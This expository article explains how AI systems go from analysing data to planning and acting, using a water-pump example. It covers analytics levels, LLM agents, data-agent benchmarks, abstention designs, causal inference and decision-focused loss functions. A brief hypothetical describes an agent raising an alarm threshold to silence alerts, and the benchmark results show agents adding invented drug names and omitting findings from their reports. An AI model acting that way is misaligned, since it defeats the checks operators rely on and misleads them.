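# From data analysis to action planning: AI systems that draw conclusions and act on them

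## The steps from data to action

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. For most of its history, people have used it to analyse data. A model scores a loan application or marks a suspicious patch on a scan, and a loan officer or radiologist then decides what to do. Many newer systems also act on their conclusions. They choose a response, plan the steps and carry them out, by sending a message, changing a file, paying a bill or switching off a machine.

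A system goes from data to finished work in seven steps. It observes, collecting data about some part of the world. It infers a conclusion, a claim about the world that may come with a stated degree of confidence. It estimates what each possible action would do and chooses one. If the choice requires more than one move, it makes a plan, which is an ordered or branching set of actions that leads towards the goal. It carries out the plan, then checks whether the world changed as intended. An action here is any output that changes something outside the system. A stop command to a motor and an order to a contractor are actions, but a figure on an analyst's screen is not.

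A hypothetical water company has vibration and temperature sensors on every pump in a pumping station. From their readings, its software concludes that a bearing in one pump is worn. The company could have set up the software to only report the worn bearing to the duty engineer, to recommend a service, or to order the service itself and stop the pump. The readings and the conclusion are the same in all three cases, but the software leaves a different share of the remaining work to people.

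| Step | In the pump example | Software that reports | Software that recommends | Software that acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read vibration and temperature | Software | Software | Software |
| Conclude | The bearing is worn | Software | Software | Software |
| Estimate effects | Compare running on, servicing and stopping | Person | Software | Software |
| Choose | Service the pump now or later | Person | Software proposes, person decides | Software |
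| Plan | Start the standby pump, stop this one, book the contractor | Person | Person | Software |
| Carry out | Send the commands and the order | Person | Person | Software |
| Check | Confirm that pressure holds and the vibration has gone | Person | Person | Software, perhaps with a person |

A purely analytical system leaves five of the seven steps to a person. Those steps depend on information that vibration sensors don't pick up, such as the contractor's weekend rate or whether the standby pump has been dismantled. In slides on automated decisions, the advisory firm Gartner (2021) listed value judgment, sanity checks, ethics and risk analysis as what people contribute. It recommended automating well-understood, repeatable decisions with manageable risk, though this is a consultancy's advice rather than a measured result.

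Researchers studying how people work with machines described a shorter version of this chain well before current systems existed. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can mix the levels, so calling a system "autonomous" means little without naming the function. The water company could let its software stop a pump within a second, because a seizing bearing requires a faster response than an engineer can give, and still leave every purchase order to people.

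### The analytics ladder

Companies that sell data analysis usually sort it into types and rank them. *Artificial Intelligence and Data Science in the Automotive Industry* (2017) gives Gartner's version, in which each type answers a different question. The answers here come from the pump example.

- Descriptive analytics: what has happened? The vibration of one pump has been rising for weeks.
- Diagnostic analytics: why did it happen? The pattern fits a worn bearing better than a loose mounting.
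- Predictive analytics: what will happen? The bearing will probably fail before winter.
- Prescriptive analytics: what should I do? Service the pump in the week when demand for water is lowest.

Analytics was originally divided into three steps: descriptive, predictive and prescriptive. IBM staff set these out in *The Analytics Journey* (2010), published by INFORMS, a professional society for operations research (the mathematics of planning and allocation). The paper had no separate step for diagnosis. It put "Why is it happening?" under descriptive analytics and "Why did something happen?" under predictive. *Data-Driven Prescriptive Analytics Applications* (Moesmann and Pedersen, 2024), a survey of 104 papers, credits IBM with the term "prescriptive" and also treats diagnosis as part of descriptive analytics. The number of steps matters less than the name of the last one, which suggests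 that the technique can do more than it actually can.

The INFORMS article of 2010 defines prescriptive analytics as mathematical techniques that compute "a set of high-value alternative actions or decisions" from a company's objectives, requirements and constraints. The usual technique is optimisation. An analyst writes the decision as a variable x, the limits (crews, budget, minimum pressure in the mains) as a set X of permitted values, and the thing to keep small as a cost c(x). An algorithm then solves

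minimise c(x), subject to x ∈ X,

which means that it searches the permitted decisions for the cheapest one. The answer is a handful of values: this pump, that crew, Tuesday. There the mathematics ends, and somebody, or some further piece of software, has to place the order. Moesmann and Pedersen accordingly describe the field as "finding and suggesting" the best options.

The term "prescriptive" is used more loosely than its definition, and some of the systems it covers do act. In Gartner's scheme it includes both decision support, which still involves a person, and full automation. *Prescriptive analytics systems revised* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2024) reviews 262 articles and identifies four types of system: advisory, executive, adaptive and self-governing.

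A lower rung can also lead straight to an action. Zohar Strinka, in INFORMS's *Do You Need a Prediction or a Prescription?* (2022), gives the example of fraud detection, which practitioners classify as prediction although it is useful only if the bank then refuses the fraudulent payments. In 2010, prediction was arguably closer to action than optimisation was. Predictive models already picked out suspicious transactions in real time, while optimisation, according to IBM's own staff, took too much computing for high-volume transactions. Whether a system acts depends on what its output is connected to, while the rung describes only the question that the computation answers.

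Moving from prediction to prescription changes what it means to be right. Hüllermeier (2021) points out in *Prescriptive Machine Learning for Automated Decision Making* that a disease exists whatever the model predicts, but there is no "true" therapy to compare a recommended one with. The same holds for the pump. A fitter can open the housing and look at the bearing, but nobody can check whether Tuesday was the best day for the repair, because the company can't observe what would have happened if it had chosen another day.

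### Language models, tools and agents

Most of the newer AI systems that act are built around a language model, a neural network that has learned to continue text. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple connected units, and during training an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Given the start of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The software around it picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The text may be a legal question, a computer program or a maintenance log, so one model can serve for very different tasks, but by itself it only produces more text.

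To do anything other than produce text, the model needs a tool, which is a function outside the model that it can call to read data, compute something or change something. The model calls a tool by writing its name and the values to pass to it, for instance to request last night's readings from one pump. An ordinary program around the model, which developers call the harness, recognises the request, runs the function and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. Some tools only read data, while others, which have grown in number in recent years, can be used to write data, send messages, make payments or switch equipment on and off.

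An agent is a system that repeatedly observes, chooses an action, carries it out and observes the result. This loop can be written in four lines. People have long disagreed about what "agent" means. The software developer Willison collected 211 definitions from readers before settling on one in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.)

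1. Observe: collect the newest data, together with the goal and the record of earlier steps.
2. Choose: have the language model propose an action, usually a tool call.
3. Carry out: check the proposed call against the rules and, if it passes, run it.
4. Observe the result: add it to the record, then stop or go back to line 1.

*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of how developers build agents, expresses the choice of action as aₜ ~ π(· | oₜ, mₜ). At step t, the model π samples an action aₜ from a probability distribution that depends on the observation oₜ and on what the system has retrieved from its memory, mₜ. Because the action is sampled, the same inputs can lead to different actions on different runs.

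The notation also doesn't show the conclusion, the estimate of effects, the choice and the plan as separate steps in the middle of the seven-step chain. An engineer can build these four as modules and test each one separately. In an agent, one network may produce all four in a single stretch of text, or leave one out, and the basic loop has no part that would catch the omission. Xu describes designs that separate some of this work again, with a planner that proposes steps and an executor that carries them out under stricter permissions and checks.

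### What a mistake costs

Suppose the water company's software mistakes a loose sensor for a faulty bearing. If the software only reports, an engineer reads the message, looks at the pump and loses part of a morning. The harm is small because, as a 2022 INFORMS article explains, a prediction by itself changes nothing, so some other process has the chance to compensate for the error. This protection is incomplete. Hüllermeier notes that a prediction can still influence the world through the people who base decisions on it. For example, an engineer who has walked out to a dozen sound pumps may well ignore the message about a faulty one.

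A mistaken recommendation already contains a decision about what to do. If the engineer investigates it, they again lose part of a morning. If they approve it without checking, the company pays for a needless service and has to do without a pump during the work. The protection a human reviewer offers therefore depends on how closely they check the recommendation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools encourages "automation bias", the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny.

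When the software acts, it sends the order and stops the pump before anyone has looked at the sensor. Pressure falls in part of the town, and an abrupt stop can send a surge through the main. The company may be able to cancel the contractor for a small fee, which would make the order a reversible action, meaning one whose effects people can undo at acceptable cost. It cannot undo a household's evening without water. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction between chatbots, which often do harm when a user acts on their output, and agents, which can do harm directly. The company is responsible for the loss of water whether software or a person stopped the pump, because accountability, as Willison puts it, remains unique to human staff.

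Software that acts has the advantage when the bearing really is worn, because it can stop the pump at three in the morning and save the shaft, while a report sits unread until the day shift arrives. If the software misses the wear, the pump seizes under all three arrangements unless an engineer notices the noise, which is less likely at a station where software has taken over the monitoring. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes what people do as well as taking tasks off them, so they made its effect on human performance the primary test of a design, ahead of reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision.

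### How much of this is new

Machines have acted on their own readings for a long time, so the shift from analysis to action is only partly new. An autopilot measures an aircraft's heading and moves the control surfaces. Industrial controllers open and close valves, and trading programs place orders faster than a trader could read them. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a design standard from the US aviation authority, already defines automation as a device independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. The water company could have bought a vibration switch decades ago, which would cut the power to the motor when the shaking passed a set level.

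Even a thermostat is an agent under the simplest definition, since it repeatedly reads the temperature and switches the boiler in response. Recent definitions are narrower. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "AI agent" only for an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt over several steps with uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, all with little or no human oversight.

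Staufer and colleagues set four tests for the products in their index rather than add another definition. A product must do most of a task without continuous input from its user. It must pursue a high-level goal (their example is "make money"), which in practice means making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. It must be able to change things on a computer and choose its own tools. And it must handle under-specified instructions and adapt to new tasks. The vibration switch works without its user, but it fails the tests for pursuing a high-level goal and adapting to new tasks. At the end of 2025, thirty products met these four tests and further ones for reach and public availability. Of those, 24 had been released or had gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025.

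The novelty is that one general system picks from an open-ended range of actions to meet a loosely worded goal. The designer of the switch fixed the input, the threshold and the single action in advance, so an engineer can test every case in an afternoon. An agent told to keep the station running and the maintenance bill down, with access to the control system and an email account, might order a bearing, shift the load to the other pumps or negotiate with the contractor. It might also do something no engineer listed or ruled out, such as raising the alarm threshold until the alerts stop, which would keep the bill down for a while.

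## Drawing conclusions from data

Observing and concluding, the first two steps of the chain, used to require an analyst who could write database queries. Much of that work can now be done by a data agent, which is a language model connected to tools that read tables and run code. The agent produces a conclusion, such as "pump 4 is wasting power", and any error in it carries into the later steps.

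### How a data agent works

Suppose a manager at the water company asks which pumps used more electricity per cubic metre of water in September than in August. A typical agent works through the question like this:

1. It reads the question and the schema, which lists the tables, their columns and the type of data in each.
2. It writes code, either in SQL (the standard language for querying databases) or in a general language such as Python, to add up energy and water by pump and month and divide one by the other.
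3. It runs the code. The database engine does the arithmetic, not the language model.
4. It inspects the result. An error message, an empty table or an absurd ratio suggests a mistake.
5. It revises the code and runs it again.
6. It states a finding: pump 4 used 12% more.

Steps 3 to 5 separate an agent from an assistant that drafts a query for somebody else to run. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes many variants, including ReFoRCE, which explores a database's columns before it settles on a query, and MatPlotAgent, which has a second model look at the finished chart and suggest corrections. The survey also notes that the feedback is often raw output or error messages, so agents repair symptoms rather than causes. Such feedback may not reveal that a query adds up the wrong column, because the query runs without an error and returns a plausible figure.

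People use "data agent" for anything from a query assistant to a system that plans a whole analysis. The survey therefore sorts data agents into six levels, modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | All the work |
| L1 | Answers requests, for instance by drafting a query | Run, check and combine the answers |
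| L2 | Runs code and corrects itself within a set procedure | Design the procedure and manage the task |
| L3 | Designs and runs its own procedure for many kinds of task | Supervise |
| L4 | Finds problems worth investigating and deals with them | Look on |
| L5 | Invents new methods | Nothing |

Zhu and colleagues place many recent systems at L2 and find none that fully reaches L3. They call the most advanced ones, including products from Google and Snowflake, "Proto-L3". These systems plan some of their own work, but mostly from a fixed set of operations, and they are better at fixing the latest step than at rethinking the whole approach. The levels measure how independently a system works with data, not whether it takes action. Some L2 agents already do, by adjusting a database's settings while they monitor its performance.

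### Set questions and open investigation

The manager specified the quantity, the pumps and the months. If the manager had only told the agent to look through the station's data and report whatever matters, the agent would have had to decide what to query and when to stop. In *Hunt Instead of Wait*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) call skill at set tasks "executional intelligence" and skill at deciding what to investigate "investigatory intelligence". They argue that most benchmarks test only executional intelligence.

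The benchmark DDR-Bench (for Deep Data Research) gives an agent a database, SQL and Python, and a one-line instruction to start analysing a particular person or company. The agent has no question to answer and no limit on the number of steps. It records its findings after each round and writes a final report when it chooses to stop. The data cover 100 hospital patients, 91 people who wore activity trackers and 100 US companies.

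The agent is scored against material it is not given. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted facts from doctors' notes and the written parts of company filings, choosing ones that an analyst could also infer from the tables. The remaining facts came from surveys of the tracker wearers. More than fifty specialists screened the resulting checklist of 2,058 facts. For the patients and companies, an agent's accuracy is the share of facts that its findings support, as judged by GPT-5 mini. For the tracker wearers, it is the share of survey questions that GPT-5 mini can answer correctly from the findings.

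Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with an average of 47.7%, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 at 38.8% and GPT-5.2 at 37.1%. Stronger models have come out since, so the ranking is dated, but how the models failed is still informative. Claude's running notes on the companies supported 78% of the facts, while its final reports supported only 61%, which suggests that it found some facts but left them out of the reports.

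Liu and colleagues also turned every checklist fact into an explicit question for one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, so that it didn't have to choose what to look for. Its average score rose to 43.2%, from 32.6% for its notes and 28.3% for its reports. With questions it scored 70.6% on the company data but 27.1% on the patient data, and it did slightly worse on the tracker data than without them. The lack of a question therefore explains much of the shortfall on company accounts and much less elsewhere. The comparison also overstates the benefit of set questions, because a question made from a checklist fact reveals exactly what the graders want.

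Liu and colleagues also went through 206 failures by hand and put 58% of them down to insufficient exploration. The agent had stopped early, missed a table, or found the right data and not dug any further. To describe how agents search, they measured how evenly each one spread its queries. If pᵢ is the share of its accesses that went to field i, and it visited n fields, the measure is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ n,

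which equals 1 when the agent visits all n fields equally often and falls towards 0 as it concentrates on a few. The more accurate runs tended to avoid both extremes.

Between a set question and no question at all lies a stated goal. Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *InsightEval*, give an agent a table and a goal and leave the questions to the agent. Each of their 100 tables has ten reference findings, which a language model drafted and people checked. Other language models grade the similarity S between the agent's findings I and the reference findings G:

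- recall = the average, over each g in G, of its best match in I;
- precision = the average, over each i in I, of its best match in G;
- F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision).

GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.34 on its own and 0.54 inside Agent Poirot, a framework that repeatedly asks questions and runs code. Agent Poirot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.59, though these models are now old. The scores are averages of graded similarity, so 0.59 doesn't mean that 59% of the findings were right. Recall was lower than precision for every agent, which is consistent with the narrow exploration in DDR-Bench.

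A business is more likely to know its question and leave the method open. *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (Łabędzki, Miziuła et al., 2026) simulates a supply chain in which some suppliers deliver poor batches of particular products. No column marks the bad batches, so the agent has to use orders, deliveries and lost sales to work out which supplier-product pairs are responsible, and list them. The score is the Jaccard index, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A is the agent's list and B is the true one. An agent that lists three of the four responsible pairs and one incorrect pair scores 3/5.

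Fifteen configurations from eight model families each made five attempts under each of four conditions. The mean over all 300 runs was 0.36. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.87 and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.65, both at their highest reasoning settings. Every other configuration averaged below 0.5, including GPT-5.4 at its low setting (0.37). The overall mean fell from 0.41 to 0.23 when the bad batches left fainter traces. A clearer prompt and ready-made summary tables made little difference.

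Some configurations solved the task perfectly in one run and failed in the next, so the data evidently held enough to find the answer. Łabędzki and colleagues therefore discount the mean score m by its relative spread, CV (the standard deviation divided by the mean):

utility = m × e^(−2.25 × CV^0.88).

On this measure, GPT-5.4 falls from 0.87 to 0.70 and GPT-5.2 from 0.65 to 0.28. The two constants come from research on how people weigh financial losses, so the size of the penalty is a choice, and five runs per condition give only a rough estimate of the spread. The raw scores alone show that one good analysis is little evidence that the next will be good.

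### Typical errors

The most ordinary mistake is to use the wrong column or unit. In a real company, the right column is hard to identify. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) describes a sales database that stored product families and individual models separately, ran on its own fiscal calendar and let a shop belong to several classes, so a total across classes could count it twice. Wu cites one agent that solved 91.2% of the tasks in Spider, an older benchmark of database questions, but 21.3% in Spider 2.0, which uses industrial databases. An agent can also misread units. If it reads a flow of 100 litres a second as 100 cubic metres an hour, the pump will appear to use 3.6 times as much energy per litre as it does.

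Benchmarks contain such errors too. Zhu and colleagues built InsightEval from the data set InsightBench, where they found a question comparing departments in a table that had no department column.

An invented figure is harder to spot when it happens to be true. Liu and colleagues checked 1,850 findings for facts that were correct but that the agent couldn't have got from its data. The average rate ranged from 0.6% to 5.7%, depending on the model, not counting invented figures that were wrong. In the hospital data, some agents limited the number of rows a query returned, didn't notice that the resulting lists of medicines were incomplete, and added drugs that doctors commonly prescribe for the diagnosis. A reader of the report would have seen what looked like a complete list.

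Missing data can also distort a result even when nothing is made up. If a broken flow meter records zero instead of leaving a blank, the average falls and the pump seems to deliver less water than it does.

An agent that can query without limit will also find patterns that are pure chance. Suppose it compares 40 operating settings with pump failures and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. If none of the settings matters, it will make two false discoveries on average. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. A careful analyst demands stronger evidence when making more comparisons, or tests the pattern again on fresh data. An agent has little reason to do either on DDR-Bench, since a false finding about a patient or company doesn't lower its checklist score. The supply-chain study does penalise false findings, because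 each innocent pair an agent reports enlarges the denominator of the Jaccard index.

More capable models often made a different mistake in DDR-Bench. They drew conclusions that went beyond what the figures supported, sometimes claiming that one thing had caused another.

### What an action needs from a conclusion

An analyst can ask an agent how sure it is that a pump bearing is worn and what the claim is based on, but software that is about to stop the pump needs those answers in a form it can use. It needs a probability, because a 30% chance of wear may justify an inspection but not a shutdown. It also needs the query, the rows it returned and the time of the readings, so that a person or program can check the claim. DDR-Bench keeps this record by linking each finding to the code and results behind it. The agent must also be able to give no answer, or it will draw conclusions even from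 a dead sensor's data.

Wu builds a design around the option of not answering. It is meant for recipients who will treat the answer as fact and can't inspect the query, such as a sales manager who doesn't read SQL. An agent that acts on a figure is in the same position and is less likely to notice that something is wrong.

The design separates a "shell", which may contain a language model, from a "kernel", which contains only deterministic code, so that the same request always produces the same query. In the water company, an engineer might type "pump 4 vibration". The shell picks out the pump and the measure, and asks for a time period. Once it has one, the kernel compares the request with a list of question templates that staff wrote in advance. If one fits, the system restates the full question in plain words, and the engineer must confirm it before the kernel fills in the fixed query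 and runs it. The language model may word the reply but can't supply the number.

If no template fits, the system declines and offers the nearest questions it can answer. Wu calls this structural abstention. The more common approach, statistical abstention, has a model produce an answer and then estimates whether to trust it. Structural abstention needs no such estimate, because the kernel cannot express a question outside its list.

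Wu led the development of such a system at Apple, where retail sales staff used it for about two years. The system had a few thousand templates. Wu publishes no figures on accuracy or use, so the case shows that the design can work in production but not how well it performed. A user may still confirm the wrong question without reading it, and a mistake in a template will give the same wrong answer every time.

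Wu then extends the rule from values to actions. A component that can fabricate may influence what the system proposes, but never what it executes. For example, the model could suggest stopping pump 4. If the suggestion were confirmed, the kernel would either translate it into exactly one command from an approved list or reject it. Wu hasn't built this version and presents it as a hypothesis.

The extension to actions protects less than the original, in which the kernel computes the values themselves. For actions, the kernel guarantees only that a command is permitted and matches what somebody confirmed, so a valid stop command can still be based on a misread sensor. The guarantee also depends on who confirms the command. If a second language model does, a component that can fabricate again determines what happens.

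### What the rule costs in coverage

The design can't answer questions that nobody foresaw, so it can't carry out the open investigation that DDR-Bench tests. Wu recommends it only if users can't check the query, the same kinds of question keep coming back, and a wrong answer does much more harm than a refusal. The survey of data agents by Zhu and colleagues lists dependence on human-designed procedures as a limitation that future systems should overcome, whereas Wu considers answers trustworthy because of that dependence.

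In a made-up example, a language model answers 100 questions and gets 85 right, with no sign of which 85. A kernel answers 60 of them correctly and declines the other 40. If a wrong answer does w units of harm and a refusal does r, the model's errors do 15w in total and the kernel's refusals do 40r. The kernel is the better choice when a wrong answer does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a refusal. That is probably true when a wrong answer would shut down a pump needlessly, but probably not when the answer is a rough figure for a planning meeting. Nobody can do this calculation for Apple's system without knowing how many questions it declined.

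Wu suggests recovering some of the lost coverage with a hybrid system in which the kernel answers the questions it can, a language model attempts the rest, and the user can see which of them produced each answer. The system still has to estimate whether the language model's answers can be trusted.

### Errors that stated confidence misses

The easiest way to get an estimate is to ask the model how confident it is. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested this in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, using small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) and arithmetic problems of two to four steps. They replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, such as one ten times too large or in hours instead of minutes, and let the model continue.

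They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside the network, to tell corrupted working from clean. Its score, the AUROC, is the probability that it ranks a random corrupted case above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe scored above 0.98 on every model, and above 0.91 even on a type of error that was absent from its training.

Almost none of this showed in what the models wrote. None of the four standard models hedged in any of its 258 runs. When asked for a confidence score, the models gave answers clustered at the two ends of the scale, and the error rates at the two ends were indistinguishable.

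The probe shows that the network contains information about the corruption, but not that the network uses it to produce the answer, so "knowing" overstates the finding. The probe also failed to predict which corrupted runs would end in a wrong answer, scoring between 0.47 and 0.53 on that task. Its output could therefore be a reason to recheck the inputs, but it can't be used to estimate the probability that a conclusion is wrong.

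Attempts to correct the model's errors had mixed results. Goel and colleagues had the model produce several continuations and kept the one with the lowest error score from the probe. With Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected four wrong answers and made no correct answers wrong. Regenerating the suspect step instead made nearly as many correct answers wrong as it corrected wrong ones.

The models got only 23 to 31% of the problems right even with clean working, so the results may not carry over to much stronger models. For models that behave this way, changing the confidence threshold doesn't help. A rule to stop the pump only when stated confidence is above 80% would pick out the same cases as a rule set at 30%, and the conclusions it accepted would be wrong about as often as the ones it rejected.

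## Estimating what an action will do and choosing one

Once the software has concluded that a pump is worn, it has to estimate what would happen if the company serviced the pump and if it did not. Past records cover both serviced and unserviced pumps, but simply comparing the two groups can mislead even if every number is correct.

### Observing and intervening

Suppose the water company examined 1,000 pumps at the start of a year and found 400 worn and 600 sound. Its engineers then serviced some of each kind, and 137 pumps failed before the year ended.

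| Pumps | Number | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn, serviced | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Worn, not serviced | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Sound, serviced | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Sound, not serviced | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| All serviced | 400 | 62 | 15.5% |
| All not serviced | 600 | 75 | 12.5% |

The serviced pumps failed more often than the others. This is accurate as a prediction, so anyone who knows only that a pump was serviced should put its risk of failure at 15.5%. But it is not a reason to stop servicing pumps, because serviced pumps failed less often than unserviced ones among both worn pumps (20% against 50%) and sound pumps (2% against 5%). Serviced pumps failed more often overall because the engineers mostly picked worn pumps, which made up 75% of the serviced group and 17% of the rest.

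Wear is a confounder, a variable that influences both the action and the outcome. To separate its effect from that of the service, statisticians distinguish two probabilities. P(Y|X) is the probability of outcome Y in cases where X happened to take a certain value. P(Y|do(X)) is the probability of Y if somebody set X to that value, which is called an intervention. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes an intervention as forcing the variable to take the value.

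The second probability can be worked out from the first under certain conditions. In the pump example, wear (z) influences whether engineers service a pump (x), and wear and service both influence whether it fails (y). The probability of any combination is therefore a product of three parts:

P(z) × P(x|z) × P(y|x,z).

The middle part describes the engineers' habits. An order to service every pump overrides those habits but changes neither how many pumps are worn nor how a worn pump responds to service. So the middle part drops out, and summing what remains over the values of z gives the adjustment formula:

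P(Y|do(X)) = Σz P(Y|X,z) P(z).

For the 1,000 pumps, with 40% of them worn, it gives:

- failure risk if the company services every pump: 0.20 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 0.6 = 9.2%;
- failure risk if it services none: 0.50 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 23%.

The raw comparison uses the same four failure rates with different weights. Its 15.5% is 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.25, where 0.75 is the share of worn pumps among those the engineers chose.

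The formula is only valid if the company has measured the confounders. If the engineers were also more likely to service pumps that sounded rough, and nobody recorded the sound, the 9.2% would be wrong and nothing in the data would reveal it. In *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) point out that more data of the same kind doesn't help, because the estimate converges on the biased value. The formula also needs some serviced and some unserviced pumps at each level of wear. If the engineers had serviced every worn pump, the company would have no unserviced worn pumps from which to calculate the 50%.

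Nobody ever sees the same individual both treated and untreated, as Abécassis, Dumas and colleagues (2024) note in *From prediction to prescription*, a review of machine learning for medical decisions. A randomised experiment gets round this by using chance to decide who gets treated, which makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. It can be expensive, since leaving 50 worn pumps unserviced for comparison would lead to 15 extra failures on average. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) also covers instrumental variables, which affect who gets treated but have no other connection to the outcome. The distance to the contractor's depot might be one, if it changes how often a pump is serviced and nothing else about the pump.

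### Expected cost and the value of looking first

To choose, the company also has to know what each outcome costs. Say that a failure costs 100,000 and a service costs 8,000. The expected cost of an option is the cost of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up:

- service every pump: 8,000 + 0.092 × 100,000 = 17,200 per pump;
- service none: 0.23 × 100,000 = 23,000 per pump.

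Software that relied on the raw comparison would service no pumps, since servicing would appear to both cost money and cause failures. The engineers' choices had cost (400 × 8,000 + 137 × 100,000) / 1,000 = 16,900 per pump. Replacing the engineers with this software would therefore cost the company 6,100 more per pump. Even servicing every pump would cost slightly more than their choices did, because the engineers had mostly serviced worn pumps.

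A better rule treats pumps differently. Service cuts the risk by 60% for both kinds of pump, so if p is a pump's failure risk without service, a service saves 0.6 × p × 100,000 on average. That exceeds its price when

p > 8,000 / 60,000 = 13.3%.

Worn pumps have a 50% risk, far above the 13.3% threshold, while sound pumps have a 5% risk, below it. The p in this rule is the risk under do(no service). A model trained on records that mix serviced and unserviced pumps does not estimate this risk, so comparing its output with the threshold would be a mistake.

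To apply the rule, the company has to know which pumps are worn. Suppose it now has a new batch with the same 40% share of worn pumps and hasn't examined them. A perfect inspection would let it service only the worn ones:

- worn pump, serviced: 8,000 + 0.20 × 100,000 = 28,000;
- sound pump, left alone: 0.05 × 100,000 = 5,000;
- average: 0.4 × 28,000 + 0.6 × 5,000 = 14,200.

The best choice without inspection was to service everything, at 17,200 a pump. The inspection is therefore worth 17,200 − 14,200 = 3,000 a pump, and the company should pay up to that amount for it. Decision theorists call this the value of information. It comes entirely from the choices the information would change, so an inspection that couldn't change the decision has no value.

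If sensors already give a probability w that a particular pump is worn, the company can use the same arithmetic to decide when to inspect it first. Without an inspection, servicing the pump is worthwhile once w exceeds 18.5%, the point at which the pump's overall risk reaches 13.3%. Below that threshold the company would leave the pump alone, so an inspection would save 22,000 (50,000 − 28,000) if the pump were worn. Above it the company would service the pump, so an inspection would save 5,000 (10,000 − 5,000) if the pump were sound. If sending a fitter to inspect the pump costs 1,000, the software should do so when w is between about 4.5% and 80%. Below that range it should do nothing, and above it, it should order the service without an inspection. This rule assumes that w is calibrated, unlike the confidence of the small language models tested in the previous section.

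### Training a model for the decision

People usually train a prediction model to make its errors small, then feed its output into an optimiser. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, propose training the model to make the resulting decisions good instead. For example, a repair van has two routes to a pumping station, which really take 30 and 40 minutes. Model A predicts 36 and 35, so the van takes the slower route and loses ten minutes. Model B predicts 10 and 80, so the van takes the faster route even though the model's errors are much larger.

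Least squares, the standard training method, adds up the squared errors. It gives Model A a penalty of 61 and Model B a penalty of 2,000. The "smart predict, then optimize" (SPO) loss is

ℓ(ĉ, c) = cᵀw*(ĉ) − z*(c).

Here c is the list of true costs and ĉ is the predicted list. The decision w*(ĉ) has the lowest predicted cost, cᵀw*(ĉ) is its true cost, and z*(c) is the true cost of the best decision. The difference between these two true costs, called regret, is ten for Model A and zero for Model B.

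The SPO loss is hard to train on. A small change in a prediction usually leaves the decision as it was and then, at some point, flips it, so the loss stays flat and suddenly jumps. Training algorithms need a slope to follow. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derive a substitute, SPO+, which is never below the SPO loss and has the bowl-like shape that optimisers handle well:

ℓ₊(ĉ, c) = max over w in S of (c − 2ĉ)ᵀw + 2ĉᵀw*(c) − z*(c),

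where S is the set of permitted decisions. For the van it gives 12 for Model A and zero for Model B. With unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the model, minimising SPO+ also minimises the true loss, provided that the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their mean and that the mean costs have a single best decision. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) still relies on SPO+ for the same reason, that the original loss is too awkward to optimise.

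Elmachtoub and Grigas tested the method on artificial data. In one experiment, a program had to find the shortest path across a 5 × 5 grid with 40 edges, whose lengths it predicted from five features. They varied how far the true relationship departed from the straight-line form the model assumed, and ran 50 simulations for each setting. When the relationship was nearly straight, least squares did about as well as SPO+, and slightly better with noisy data. As the relationship became more curved, SPO+ outperformed least squares. Random forests, which aren't limited to straight lines, matched SPO+ only with 5,000 training examples. A portfolio problem with 50 assets gave a similar pattern.

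So the method helps most when the model is too simple for the world, which is common, but the evidence comes from simulated data and from problems whose objective is linear in the unknown quantities. Doubling every prediction also leaves the SPO loss unchanged, so the model may choose the right route while its travel times are useless for telling a customer when the van will arrive. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest mixing the two losses to keep the predictions realistic.

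### Choosing well with poor estimates

Fernández-Loría and Provost carry the same thought over to causal effects. Let Y(1) be the outcome that a customer (or a pump) would have with the treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it. The effect for cases with features x is

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

where E denotes an average. Where a higher Y is better, the best action is to treat when τ(x) is above zero, or above whatever the treatment costs. The action depends on which side of the line the effect falls, and its exact size doesn't matter. Servicing a worn pump lowers its failure risk by 30 percentage points, and the service pays for itself at 8. An estimate of 12 or 60 would be badly wrong and still lead to the right decision, whereas an estimate of 7 would not.

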